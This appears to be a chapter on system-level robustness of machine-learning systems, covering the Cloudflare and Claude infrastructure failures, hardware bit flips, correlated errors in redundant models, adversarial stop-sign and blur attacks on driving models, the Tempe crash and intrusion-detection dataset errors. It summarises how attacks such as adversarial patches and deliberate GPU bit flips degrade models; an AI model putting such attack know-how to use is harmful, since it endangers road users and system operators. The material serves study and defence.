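The faulty file at Cloudflare was an oversized input. It lists the features the model uses, and a database query regenerates it every five minutes. A change in database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, so the list grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The proxy had reserved memory for 200, and the newer version of the proxy crashed when the list exceeded that. At first the change had reached only part of the database, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing, which led the engineers to suspect an attack.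 They needed about three hours to restore most traffic.

Preprocessing that differs between training and use, like the faulty resizing step, can be harder to notice. If the training software stores each pixel in the order red, green, blue, but the car's software delivers blue, green, red, the model receives stop signs as blue signs. Every number is still within its valid range, so the software doesn't crash.

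A related mismatch, between two parts of the software that runs the language model Claude, was discovered in December 2024. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the model calculated the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in 16-bit numbers, but a compiler converted some operations to 32-bit numbers. The operations then sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped from consideration.

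Correct answers can also come too late. At 108 km/h, a car travels another 15 metres if a label arrives half a second late. This delay would not lower the score on an accuracy test that waits for every answer. During the Cloudflare outage, responses slowed partly because the debugging systems used so much processing power to record the errors.

Outside services add failures that the developers can't fix themselves. Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost access to data on the reputation of internet addresses. Email delivery continued, but the filter detected spam less accurately. Similarly, because of three new bugs in the software that runs Claude, companies with products built on it could get worse answers in August 2025 even if they hadn't changed their own code. A service can also become unavailable. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a December outage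 in which a routing mistake stopped requests to several models from completing for 78 minutes.

Human reviewers have limited capacity too. Suppose a team can check 1,000 uncertain images a day and normally receives 800. During five days of fog it receives 1,500 a day, which leaves 2,500 unchecked. Once the fog clears, the team can work through only 200 extra images a day, so the backlog lasts another 12.5 days. The reviewers could keep up by spending less time on each image, but then they would catch fewer errors. An evaluation that assumes careful review of every image would miss both the backlog and the missed errors.

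### Hardware faults

Model weights are often stored as 16-bit numbers, in which some bits set the scale (the exponent) and others the fine detail. In one common format, flipping the last detail bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768. A single flip can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on the bit's position.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, deliberately flipped bits in the memory of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. One flipped bit reduced the accuracy of five image recognisers by 56% to 80%. Error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair flips, was off in this experiment. It helps against accidental flips, but *GPUThor* (2026) found that it is not a secure defence against deliberate ones on these processors.

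Error-correcting memory also can't help if the processor miscalculates, because the memory will preserve the wrong result. Meta (2025), which runs very large computing clusters, reports that such silent data corruption now occurs in about one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 devices has a 63% chance of at least one fault, assuming faults are independent. The effects can depend on temperature, voltage and the exact numbers in the calculation, so a device may pass a test and still corrupt a later result.

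### Defences and their assumptions

Input validation checks data before the system uses them, for instance by confirming that an image has the right size and a recent timestamp. It depends on developers knowing what valid data look like and checking every source. Cloudflare had trusted the feature file because its own software produced it, and afterwards planned to check such files as strictly as data from users. The system also needs a sensible response when a check fails. The limit of 200 features was in effect a check, but the newer proxy crashed when the file exceeded it, although it could have kept the previous file.

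Checks can give wrong results. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes software that checked a file's size before decompressing it. A faulty processor sometimes calculated the size of a non-empty file as zero, so the software skipped the file and it went missing from the database.

Runtime monitors watch a system while it works. They help only if a failure leaves a measurable trace that someone sees in time. Meta's most thorough hardware tests take 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines, while another tool runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers them in days. Meta also describes repeating randomly chosen training steps on spare machines and stopping if the results differ. This catches errors that leave no other trace, but it requires extra machines and data transfers. Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the 2025 bugs partly because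 Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could inspect.

Abstention means withholding uncertain answers. Suppose a recogniser makes 50 errors on 1,000 signs, and 40 of them are among the 100 answers with the lowest confidence. If it withholds those 100 answers, it makes 10 errors on the remaining 900 signs, so its accuracy on the signs it answers rises from 95% to 98.9%. Abstention assumes that confidence is usually lower for wrong answers, but this may not hold under an attack or after a hardware fault. It also assumes that someone can deal with the 100 unanswered signs.

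A safe fallback puts the system into a state that does little harm. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions railway software in the Gothenburg area that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, the wing-flap control system disconnected if two programs kept differing by more than a set amount, and the crew had backup procedures for landing. Stopping is not always a safe fallback, because although a train can wait at a red signal, a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. The zero scores from Cloudflare's older proxy were a poor fallback because customers' blocking rules treated zero as a sign of a bot.

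Rollback restores an earlier version. Cloudflare ended most of its outage by reinstalling an old feature file, and Anthropic ended its December outage by undoing the routing change. Rollback works only if the earlier version was sound and is still compatible with the rest of the system. It also does not remove a cause that lies elsewhere. Meta warns that a training run restarted from a saved copy will eventually fail again if the faulty machine is still in the cluster.

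### Redundancy and common causes

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a job. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as darkness, that makes both fail together. The probability becomes

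0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third detector with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 1 in 10,000, so the manufacturer would do better to work on the darkness problem. The second detector also adds false alarms. If each raises one in 1% of empty scenes, independently of the other, the car will brake for nothing in almost 2% of them.

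Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on the same million random cases and checked the results against a well-tested 28th program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was correct more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

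The students had made some of the same mistakes without discussing the project. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The programs were short, and Knight and Leveson did not generalise from a single problem. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

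When failures are very rare, testing can seldom show whether they are independent. To show with 95% confidence that the two detectors miss the same pedestrian less than once in a million cases, a tester would need about 3 million representative cases without a joint miss. Multiplying the detectors' individual miss rates avoids the need for so many cases, but assumes that the misses are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption at the failure rates life-critical software requires.

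Learned models also often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 language models was correct on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could tell from the votes alone which model to trust.

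*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) turns this into a general limit. If all the models fail on a share β of questions, no method that selects one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. On open-ended questions, estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together understated β by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated. Redundancy is more useful when the components have different weaknesses, as a camera and a laser sensor do, though even these may depend on the same power supply.

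### Fault injection and fuzzing

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately causing faults, such as disconnecting a camera, delaying a message or flipping a bit. Each injected fault is an intervention, written do(M = m) in the robustness formula, and the tester compares its outcome with that of a run without the fault.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three small language models on 13 sets of questions. They flipped one bit per run, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result, and repeated this ten times for each question. Averaged over the three models, the largest drop in accuracy on any set was 4.25 percentage points for multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points for mathematics and programming tasks. On ten of the 13 sets, even the most damaging type of fault lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. On programming tasks, flipped weights did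 more damage than flipped intermediate results, because a damaged weight remains in use for the rest of the answer.

Averages like these can hide rare but severe failures. *RangeGuard* (2026) injected an average of only 0.15 flipped bits per trial into language models, yet accuracy still collapsed in 1 trial in 100. If a model scores 80% in 99 trials and zero in the hundredth, its average falls by just 0.8 points. Testers should therefore report the worst trials alongside the average.

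The results apply only to the kinds of fault injected, and only where the system worked before the faults were introduced. Some of the models that Huang and colleagues tested were close to guessing on questions in less widely spoken languages, so the small effect of flipped bits on those scores is little evidence of robustness.

Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random, malformed or extreme inputs. For Cloudflare's proxy, a fuzzer could have generated feature files with no entries, duplicate entries, exactly 200 entries and 201 entries. Fuzzing works best when failures are obvious, such as crashes or hangs. If a sign recogniser gives a wrong label, the fuzzer needs some way to detect the error. It can check a rule, for example that slightly dimming an image should not change its label, or compare the output with that of a trusted program, as Knight and Leveson did. Both methods can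 miss errors, because a recogniser may give the same wrong label before and after dimming, and a trusted program may have the same fault as the one under test.

### How errors shrink or grow

Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, define a fault as the cause of a change in a system's state that may lead to failure, meaning that the system no longer performs its intended function. The effect of a fault depends on the other components. If the recogniser misreads a sign in one video frame, software that combines several frames can absorb the error, while a dashboard that displays each label passes it on and a rule that brakes hard in response to a single label amplifies it.

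Huang and colleagues found that faults in the early and middle stages of a language model did less damage than faults in the last three or four, because later stages could partly correct them. Damage spreads out in steps that expand a list of numbers into a longer one and becomes concentrated in steps that compress it. On a set of yes-or-no questions, faults in a compressing step of the last stage reduced one model's accuracy from 84.0% to 76.8%. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) points out that if a fault changes an output token, the error can grow as the text continues, because the model uses that token to choose the next ones.

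The initial size of a hardware error during training is a poor predictor of its eventual effect. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some large errors fade, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. In the worst cases, one invalid result from a single processor spreads through the shared calculations and stops a whole cluster.

Ordinary infrastructure can amplify errors too. One of the 2025 bugs sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers far more often than average. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts, made worse by retries, slowed the customer dashboard after engineers had replaced the faulty file.

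Absorbing an error can hide the fault that caused it. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for disappearing tokens. The following August its engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast but approximate search for the most probable tokens.

### When better parts make a worse system

Components can also depend on each other's errors. Suppose a distance estimator always reads 10% too short, and engineers tune the brakes to start when it reads 45 metres. The car then starts braking at an actual distance of 50 metres. If someone corrects the estimator but leaves the brakes alone, the car will start braking 5 metres later. The engineers can easily fix this by tuning the brakes again.

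*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that improving one model can make others perform worse, even after developers retrain them. The test system estimated depth from a pair of cameras and passed the result to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. A new training method reduced the depth model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21. After the detectors were retrained on the better depth estimates, one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and one pedestrian detector's fell from 34.42 to 27.64. A second pedestrian detector's score on the same measure hardly changed.

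The car detector probably got worse because the new depth model was better for nearby objects but worse for distant ones, and most cars were far away. This explanation does not work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. But the pedestrian detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed them from the training data, the new depth model raised the detector's score from 30.53 to 34.20 instead of lowering it.

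A team that replaces one model should retest the whole system, even if the new model is better on its own test set.

### Is this just software reliability?

One could reasonably object that "system robustness" is a new name for ordinary software reliability, since much of this could have happened without any machine learning. Cloudflare's proxy would have crashed in the same way if the oversized file had contained a list of banned words. Redundancy, fallback and rollback are older than modern AI, and the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment wrote conventional programs.

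The objection is largely right about crashes and outages, and developers of AI systems should use the established methods for them. Learned models are more prone to silent failure than conventional software, and this is a common reply to the objection. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* contrasts a server that crashes with a vision system that mistakes a truck for the sky. But the difference is one of degree, because conventional software can also fail silently, as the missing files at Meta show.

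A stronger reply is that learned models lack exact specifications. An engineer can state exactly what a file-size calculation should return and check any answer against that, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers use examples instead. Wu and colleagues attribute the dependence between models to this lack of an explicit specification. A developer can replace a conventional module with another that meets the same specification, but when a learned model is replaced, the next component may rely on undocumented patterns in the old model's output.

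Learned components make several older methods harder to apply. Validation can confirm that an image has the right format, but not that it resembles the training data closely enough for the model to work. Two models from different suppliers may make the same errors because they were trained on the same web pages. After an update, engineers can't simply check the new model against a specification, so they have to estimate from examples whether the system still works correctly.

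## The three layers in autonomous driving

A sign recogniser is only one link in the chain between a car's camera and its brakes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, divide driving software into perception, localisation, planning and control. With the sensors added and perception split into its two main steps, the chain looks like this:

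- Sensing: cameras record images, while lidar and radar measure distances.
- Detection: a model finds objects in these readings and labels them, for example as a stop sign or a pedestrian.
- Tracking: software links the detections in successive frames, so that the car has a record of where each object has been.
- Localisation: the car works out its own position.
- Planning: software predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path and speed.
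- Control: software turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

An end-to-end model does most of this in a single network that turns sensor readings directly into a path or driving commands. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) explains the trade-off. Training the network as a whole avoids the build-up of errors from one separately trained module to the next. But the network's parts exchange long lists of numbers instead of labelled objects, so an engineer can't simply look up whether the car detected a stop sign. With separate modules, a tester can compare the detector's labels with what the car does.

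### Rain, darkness and the training data

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, had a simulated car approach a stop sign at 30 mph in different weather. Five detectors, which had learned from a general collection of everyday photographs, looked for the sign. The researchers averaged the detectors' confidence and checked whether it reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, which they calculated as

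stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f).

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, the formula gives about 26 metres on a dry road (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on a wet one (f = 0.25).

In clear daylight, average confidence passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. In one rainy daytime run, it was only about 0.05 at the stopping distance and did not reach 0.75 until the car was 11 or 12 metres from the sign. A parked ambulance also hid part of the sign in that run. With the same ambulance and no rain, confidence still did not reach 0.75 until about 13.5 metres, so the ambulance caused most of the delay. Of the weather and lighting conditions, fog and darkness had the largest effects, and fog lowered confidence even when nothing blocked the view.

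The test was also lenient because it used the dry-road stopping distance even for rain. On a wet road, the car would have to recognise the sign from about twice as far away.

Since these detectors were already trained, the experiment mainly concerns the algorithmic layer. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined the data layer, using an end-to-end model that steers a Volkswagen Passat and was trained on 292,000 camera images, each paired with a steering command. After further training on artificially disturbed images, the model handled rain, glare and sensor artefacts better and drove as well as before in ordinary conditions. Gaps in the original training data therefore explain at least part of its earlier weakness. However, the researchers tested the model on the same 450-metre street where they had collected the images.

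### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

Someone who puts an adversarial sticker on a stop sign presumably wants cars to drive past it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that earlier studies of such attacks had measured only how often the detector missed the sign, and they set out to measure what the car would do.

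The researchers printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns on them and filmed them from a driver's position at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They then ran detectors on the film and recorded how often each one found the sign at each distance. In a simulator, a car with a tracker, a planner and controllers drove towards a stop sign, and the researchers hid the sign from the car as often as the real detector had missed it at that distance. This is a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions affect what it observes next. If the simulated car slows down, it gets more looks at the sign before reaching the stop line. An open-loop test plays the same recording whatever the system does.

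The study covered five pairings of attack and detector, drawn from three attack methods and four detectors. The attacks succeeded on 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaging about 45%. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, none of the attacks caused a violation in ten runs per setting.

Ten runs are a small sample, since a car that ran the sign 25% of the time would have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without a violation. The 71.2% figure also overstates the strongest attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, the old YOLOv2, never found even an unaltered sign from more than 25 metres away. By the same average, it missed the unaltered sign on 66.4% of frames, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

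### Why the car still stopped

The timing of the misses matters more than their number. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a).

With hard braking of 6 m/s², that is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. The car has to know about the sign by then. The detection rates for YOLOv5, a newer detector, show why the attack on it failed:

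| Distance from the sign | Frames with the unaltered sign detected | Frames with the attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% |

The attack worked almost perfectly beyond 30 metres, where the car did not yet need to brake. By the time the car needed to brake, the detector was finding the sign in nearly every frame.

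This protection depends on how hard the car brakes. With gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and at that distance the attack hid the sign completely. When Wang and colleagues tested this setting with three versions of the tracker, the same attack led to violations in 20% to 50% of runs. With hard braking, it led to none. The detector and the sticker were the same, so braking alone determined whether the system was robust to the attack. The attack may not have caused all the violations, since the detector found even the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames at 36 metres.

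### From frames to a decision

A car doesn't have to detect the sign in every frame. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss it on 70% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

so there is a 97% chance of at least one detection. At 20 frames per second, ten frames take half a second, in which a car at 30 mph covers less than 7 metres.

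One detection may not be enough, however, because a car that reacted to every brief detection would often brake for nothing. One tracker setting that Wang and colleagues tested, taken from the driving software Baidu Apollo, starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. With this setting, a 70% miss rate is much more harmful before tracking begins than after. The chance of four successive detections within ten frames is only about 4%. But if the car is already tracking the sign, the chance of six successive misses within ten frames is 26%, so it will usually keep the sign in memory.

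All these figures assume that misses in different frames are independent, which is doubtful because frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show the same sign from almost the same angle and in the same light. In the extreme case, an attack might hide the sign throughout 70% of approaches and not at all in the other 30%. The miss rate per frame would still be 70%, but the chance of at least one detection in ten frames would fall from 97% to 30%. The simulations by Vassilev and colleagues contain long runs of misses like this. With the ambulance in the way, average confidence stayed near zero over a long stretch of the approach.

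The simulation by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, dropped each detection at random, so misses were independent within each distance range. One attack on YOLOv3 produced a miss rate of 9.6% at 15 to 20 metres. At that rate, the probability of six independent misses in a row is less than one in a million. If real misses come in long runs, the probability of six in a row could be as high as 9.6%, and a real car might lose track of the sign far more often than the simulated one did.

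### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attack methods to account for the whole vehicle. Violations rose from zero to an average of about 70% of runs across six combinations of detector and speed. The rate ranged from 10% in one combination to 100% in three others.

The success rate per frame was a poor guide to violations here. The original attack on YOLOv2 succeeded on 71.2% of frames but caused no violations. A redesigned attack on YOLOv3 succeeded on slightly fewer frames, 70.4%, but caused violations in 40% of runs at 25 mph and in every run at 30 mph. The detectors differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but ranking the two attacks by success per frame would have placed the one that caused no violations first.

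Wang and colleagues also tested a published attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian from the detector. Without any redesign, it led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs. The reassuring result is therefore specific to stop signs, and to certain trackers and brakes. However, all the redesigned attacks assumed that the attacker had full access to the detector, which a real attacker may not have, and nobody tried them on a moving car.

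### End-to-end models in closed-loop tests

Sahu and colleagues attacked two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated route of 1,130 metres. They measured the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, so a car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. One attack blurred the camera images:

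| Images blurred | Transfuser's driving score | Interfuser's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in eleven | 36 | 70.0 |
| One in four | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring one camera image in eleven, or about two per second, cut Transfuser's score by almost two thirds.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the commands that reach the car. If they are right, the controller is a defence at the system layer, though the two models differ in other ways too. The controller also made Interfuser stop unnecessarily and run out of time, so it scored only 74.2 without an attack.

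The other attacks gave much less regular results. Interfuser scored a perfect 100 under three of the nine settings of an attack that adds coloured stripes to the image, which is better than it scored with no attack. The stripes are unlikely to have improved its driving. Scores on a single route probably depend heavily on chance, such as whether a stripe covers something important at the wrong moment. The large drops under heavy blur are convincing, but small differences between settings mean little.

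Lambertenghi and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop results on the Passat. They applied 72 artificial disturbances to camera images and lidar readings, first in recordings and then, where the software was fast enough, during live driving. Some camera disturbances that looked mild in the recordings caused lane departures or collisions on the road, while others that looked serious had little visible effect. Losses in detection also predicted driving failures poorly for a separate system that relied on lidar.

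Two cars with the same average steering error can drift by different amounts. A car whose heading is wrong by one degree, alternately left and right, stays roughly in its lane, but one whose heading is always one degree too far left drifts about 44 centimetres in three seconds at 30 km/h. In a closed loop, the drift also changes the next camera images, and the model may handle those worse.

A car's performance can also change while the model stays the same. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) places existing driving models inside a larger software system and tests them on Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of unusual situations. On its own, the model AutoMoT completed 64% of the routes successfully. Inside the system, it completed 89%, and its driving score rose from 74.8 to 87.4. The developers had extended their system to handle this benchmark's conditions, which may have helped, but the score also rose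 from 79.5 to 91.8 on routes they had held back.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a method that lets models adapt while driving. Under heavy image noise, it raised the driving scores of all five models tested. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the tests used only ten routes and the paper reports the highest-scoring version of the method where several were available.

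Closed-loop tests can also measure the wrong thing. Bench2Drive, the leading benchmark of this kind, has 220 simulated routes of about 150 metres each, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026). *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary, which fell to 0.06 with a corrected measure. A developer who relied on the original score could improve it by having the car block the road.

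### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software did:

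| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label alternated between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The label changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label changed back to "other", and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label became "bicycle" again, now directly in the car's path, and the software held back from braking for one second |
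| 0.2 | The software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in about 42 metres even with Uber's software limiting braking to 7 m/s² and restricting how quickly it could build up. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label it discarded its record of her movement. It then treated her as stationary, or as travelling along the next lane. The tracker's memory made up for the detector's errors in the stop-sign tests, but in Tempe the rule that discarded past movement made the detector's errors worse.

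Several other protections were missing. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and the software would not brake at full force just to soften an unavoidable crash. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own automatic braking, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

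The operator, who was the last safeguard, had spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards her phone, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

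### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025). Driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. According to a photo caption in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025), one of the cars could not detect the traffic lights.

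Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, and later began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. The company has an interest in how the public sees the event, and its account omits how many cars got stuck and for how long.

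If the explanation is right, a test at one junction where the traffic lights had failed would have missed the problem. Waymo says that its approach had worked in smaller outages. The domain in the definition of robustness has to include the number of lights that fail at once, because cars that behave independently on an ordinary day all depend on the same pool of helpers in a power cut.

### Assigning the causes to layers

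Most of the causes of the two events belong to the system layer, but several could go elsewhere:

| Cause | Layer | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: the label kept changing | Algorithmic | More training images of people pushing bicycles at night might have prevented it, which would make it a data problem |
| Tempe: each new label erased the record of movement | System | The rule did harm only because the detector was unstable |
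| Tempe: the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk | System | Nothing failed or changed, so this may be an incomplete specification rather than a lack of robustness |
| Tempe: the software delayed and limited braking | System | Uber was compensating for false alarms, some of which may have come from the detector |
| Tempe: Volvo's braking was off | System | Uber's arrangement removed this safeguard deliberately, so it did not fail |
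| Tempe: the operator was looking at her phone | System | This counts only if the operator is part of the system |
| San Francisco: the traffic lights went dark | System | A dark light is also an unusual input to the model |
| San Francisco: cars asked for confirmation | System | If the requests came from a model's low confidence, the cause is partly algorithmic |
| San Francisco: requests piled up | System | There is little to dispute |

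Uber's inadequate safety culture is a property of the company rather than of any of the layers, and it helps to explain why several of the safeguards were missing at once.

No cause falls clearly into the data layer, perhaps because data problems are harder to see after an accident. The car's logs show when a label changed, but not which training images would have kept it stable. Fortune reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This doesn't show which layer was at fault, because Uber had changed several parts of the software by then. To separate the layers' effects, its engineers would have had to replay the recording with one change at a time, such as a retrained detector with the old tracking rule, and then the old detector with a tracker that kept its history.

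## The three layers in network intrusion detection

Replaying a recording with one change at a time is much easier for computer networks than for car crashes. A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic for signs of attack. Several institutes have published recordings of network traffic that anyone can reprocess with different software.

### From packets to an alert

Computers send data in packets, small units that carry the addresses of the sender and the receiver. A detection system can look inside packets for known attack patterns, but encryption now hides much of their content. Many systems therefore use flow records, which El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, describe as compact summaries of who communicated with whom. An alert comes about like this:

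1. A flow exporter groups packets that share the same two addresses, the same two port numbers (which identify the programs at each end) and the same protocol. It closes the record when the connection ends or a time limit passes.
2. Software computes features from the record, such as its duration, the number of packets and the average gap between them.
3. A model turns the features into a score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alert.
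5. An analyst investigates the alert and decides what to do.

When an attacker guesses passwords for a file server, each guess may produce a short flow that looks much like an employee mistyping a password, and only the repetition reveals the attack. Most models score each flow separately, so they can miss evidence spread over many flows.

Like the image-resizing step in a car, the exporter belongs to the system layer when it runs on a live network and to the data layer when it prepares a training set.

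### Errors in a standard dataset

CIC-IDS2017 is one of the most widely used network intrusion detection datasets. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created it in July 2017 by simulating 25 users and attacks on their network over five days. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the recorded packets and the exporter's source code and found errors at almost every stage.

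In one error, the exporter closed the record of a TCP connection after the first closing signal, although the connection ends only when both sides have sent one. The few remaining packets became a separate record with the same label as the original flow. These extra records made up 25.9% of the dataset. A model could classify them correctly by recognising how a particular attack tool closes its connections, which is unrelated to the attack itself.

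The labels were also unreliable. The institute had labelled all traffic between certain addresses during a certain period as an attack, whatever it contained. Many of the flows labelled as attacks carried no data from the attacker, for instance because the victim's server had already stopped responding. When Engelen and colleagues corrected the records and set the empty flows aside, the class for guessing passwords on websites shrank from 1,507 flows to 151, and the class for botnets (networks of hijacked computers) shrank from 1,956 to 738. A model trained on the original data had learned to recognise botnet traffic by its failed connections.

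Relabelling cannot fix an attack that was carried out incorrectly. One tool was supposed to exhaust a web server's capacity by keeping connections open, but it asked the server to close them.

A common measure for detectors is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

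A random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, had an overall F1 of 0.99 both before and after the corrections, but its F1 on botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. The overall F1 barely reflected this change because botnet flows were less than 0.1% of the original data. The corrections also changed the test set, so part of the rise may come from more accurate scoring rather than a better model.

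In *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, Pekar and Jozsa (2024) compared five versions of the dataset, including two they had produced. A random forest scored highly on all five, which they interpret as resilience to flawed data. They also warn that high scores can hide flaws, and I find this reading more convincing. As with the contractor's mislabelled road signs, a model can learn an error from the training data and then be scored as correct for repeating it in the test.

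The corrected versions also contained errors. Engelen and colleagues' version still labelled as harmless about 64,000 flows from a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports to see which services answer. Some of its records also contain more than 100 closing signals, because the repaired exporter kept updating flows it had already marked as finished.

### Learning which machine sent the traffic

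Every packet carries a time-to-live, a number that stops lost packets from circulating forever. The sender's operating system sets it, usually to 64 on Linux and macOS or 128 on Windows, and each router subtracts one. A packet that arrives with a value of 126 therefore probably came from a Windows machine through two routers.

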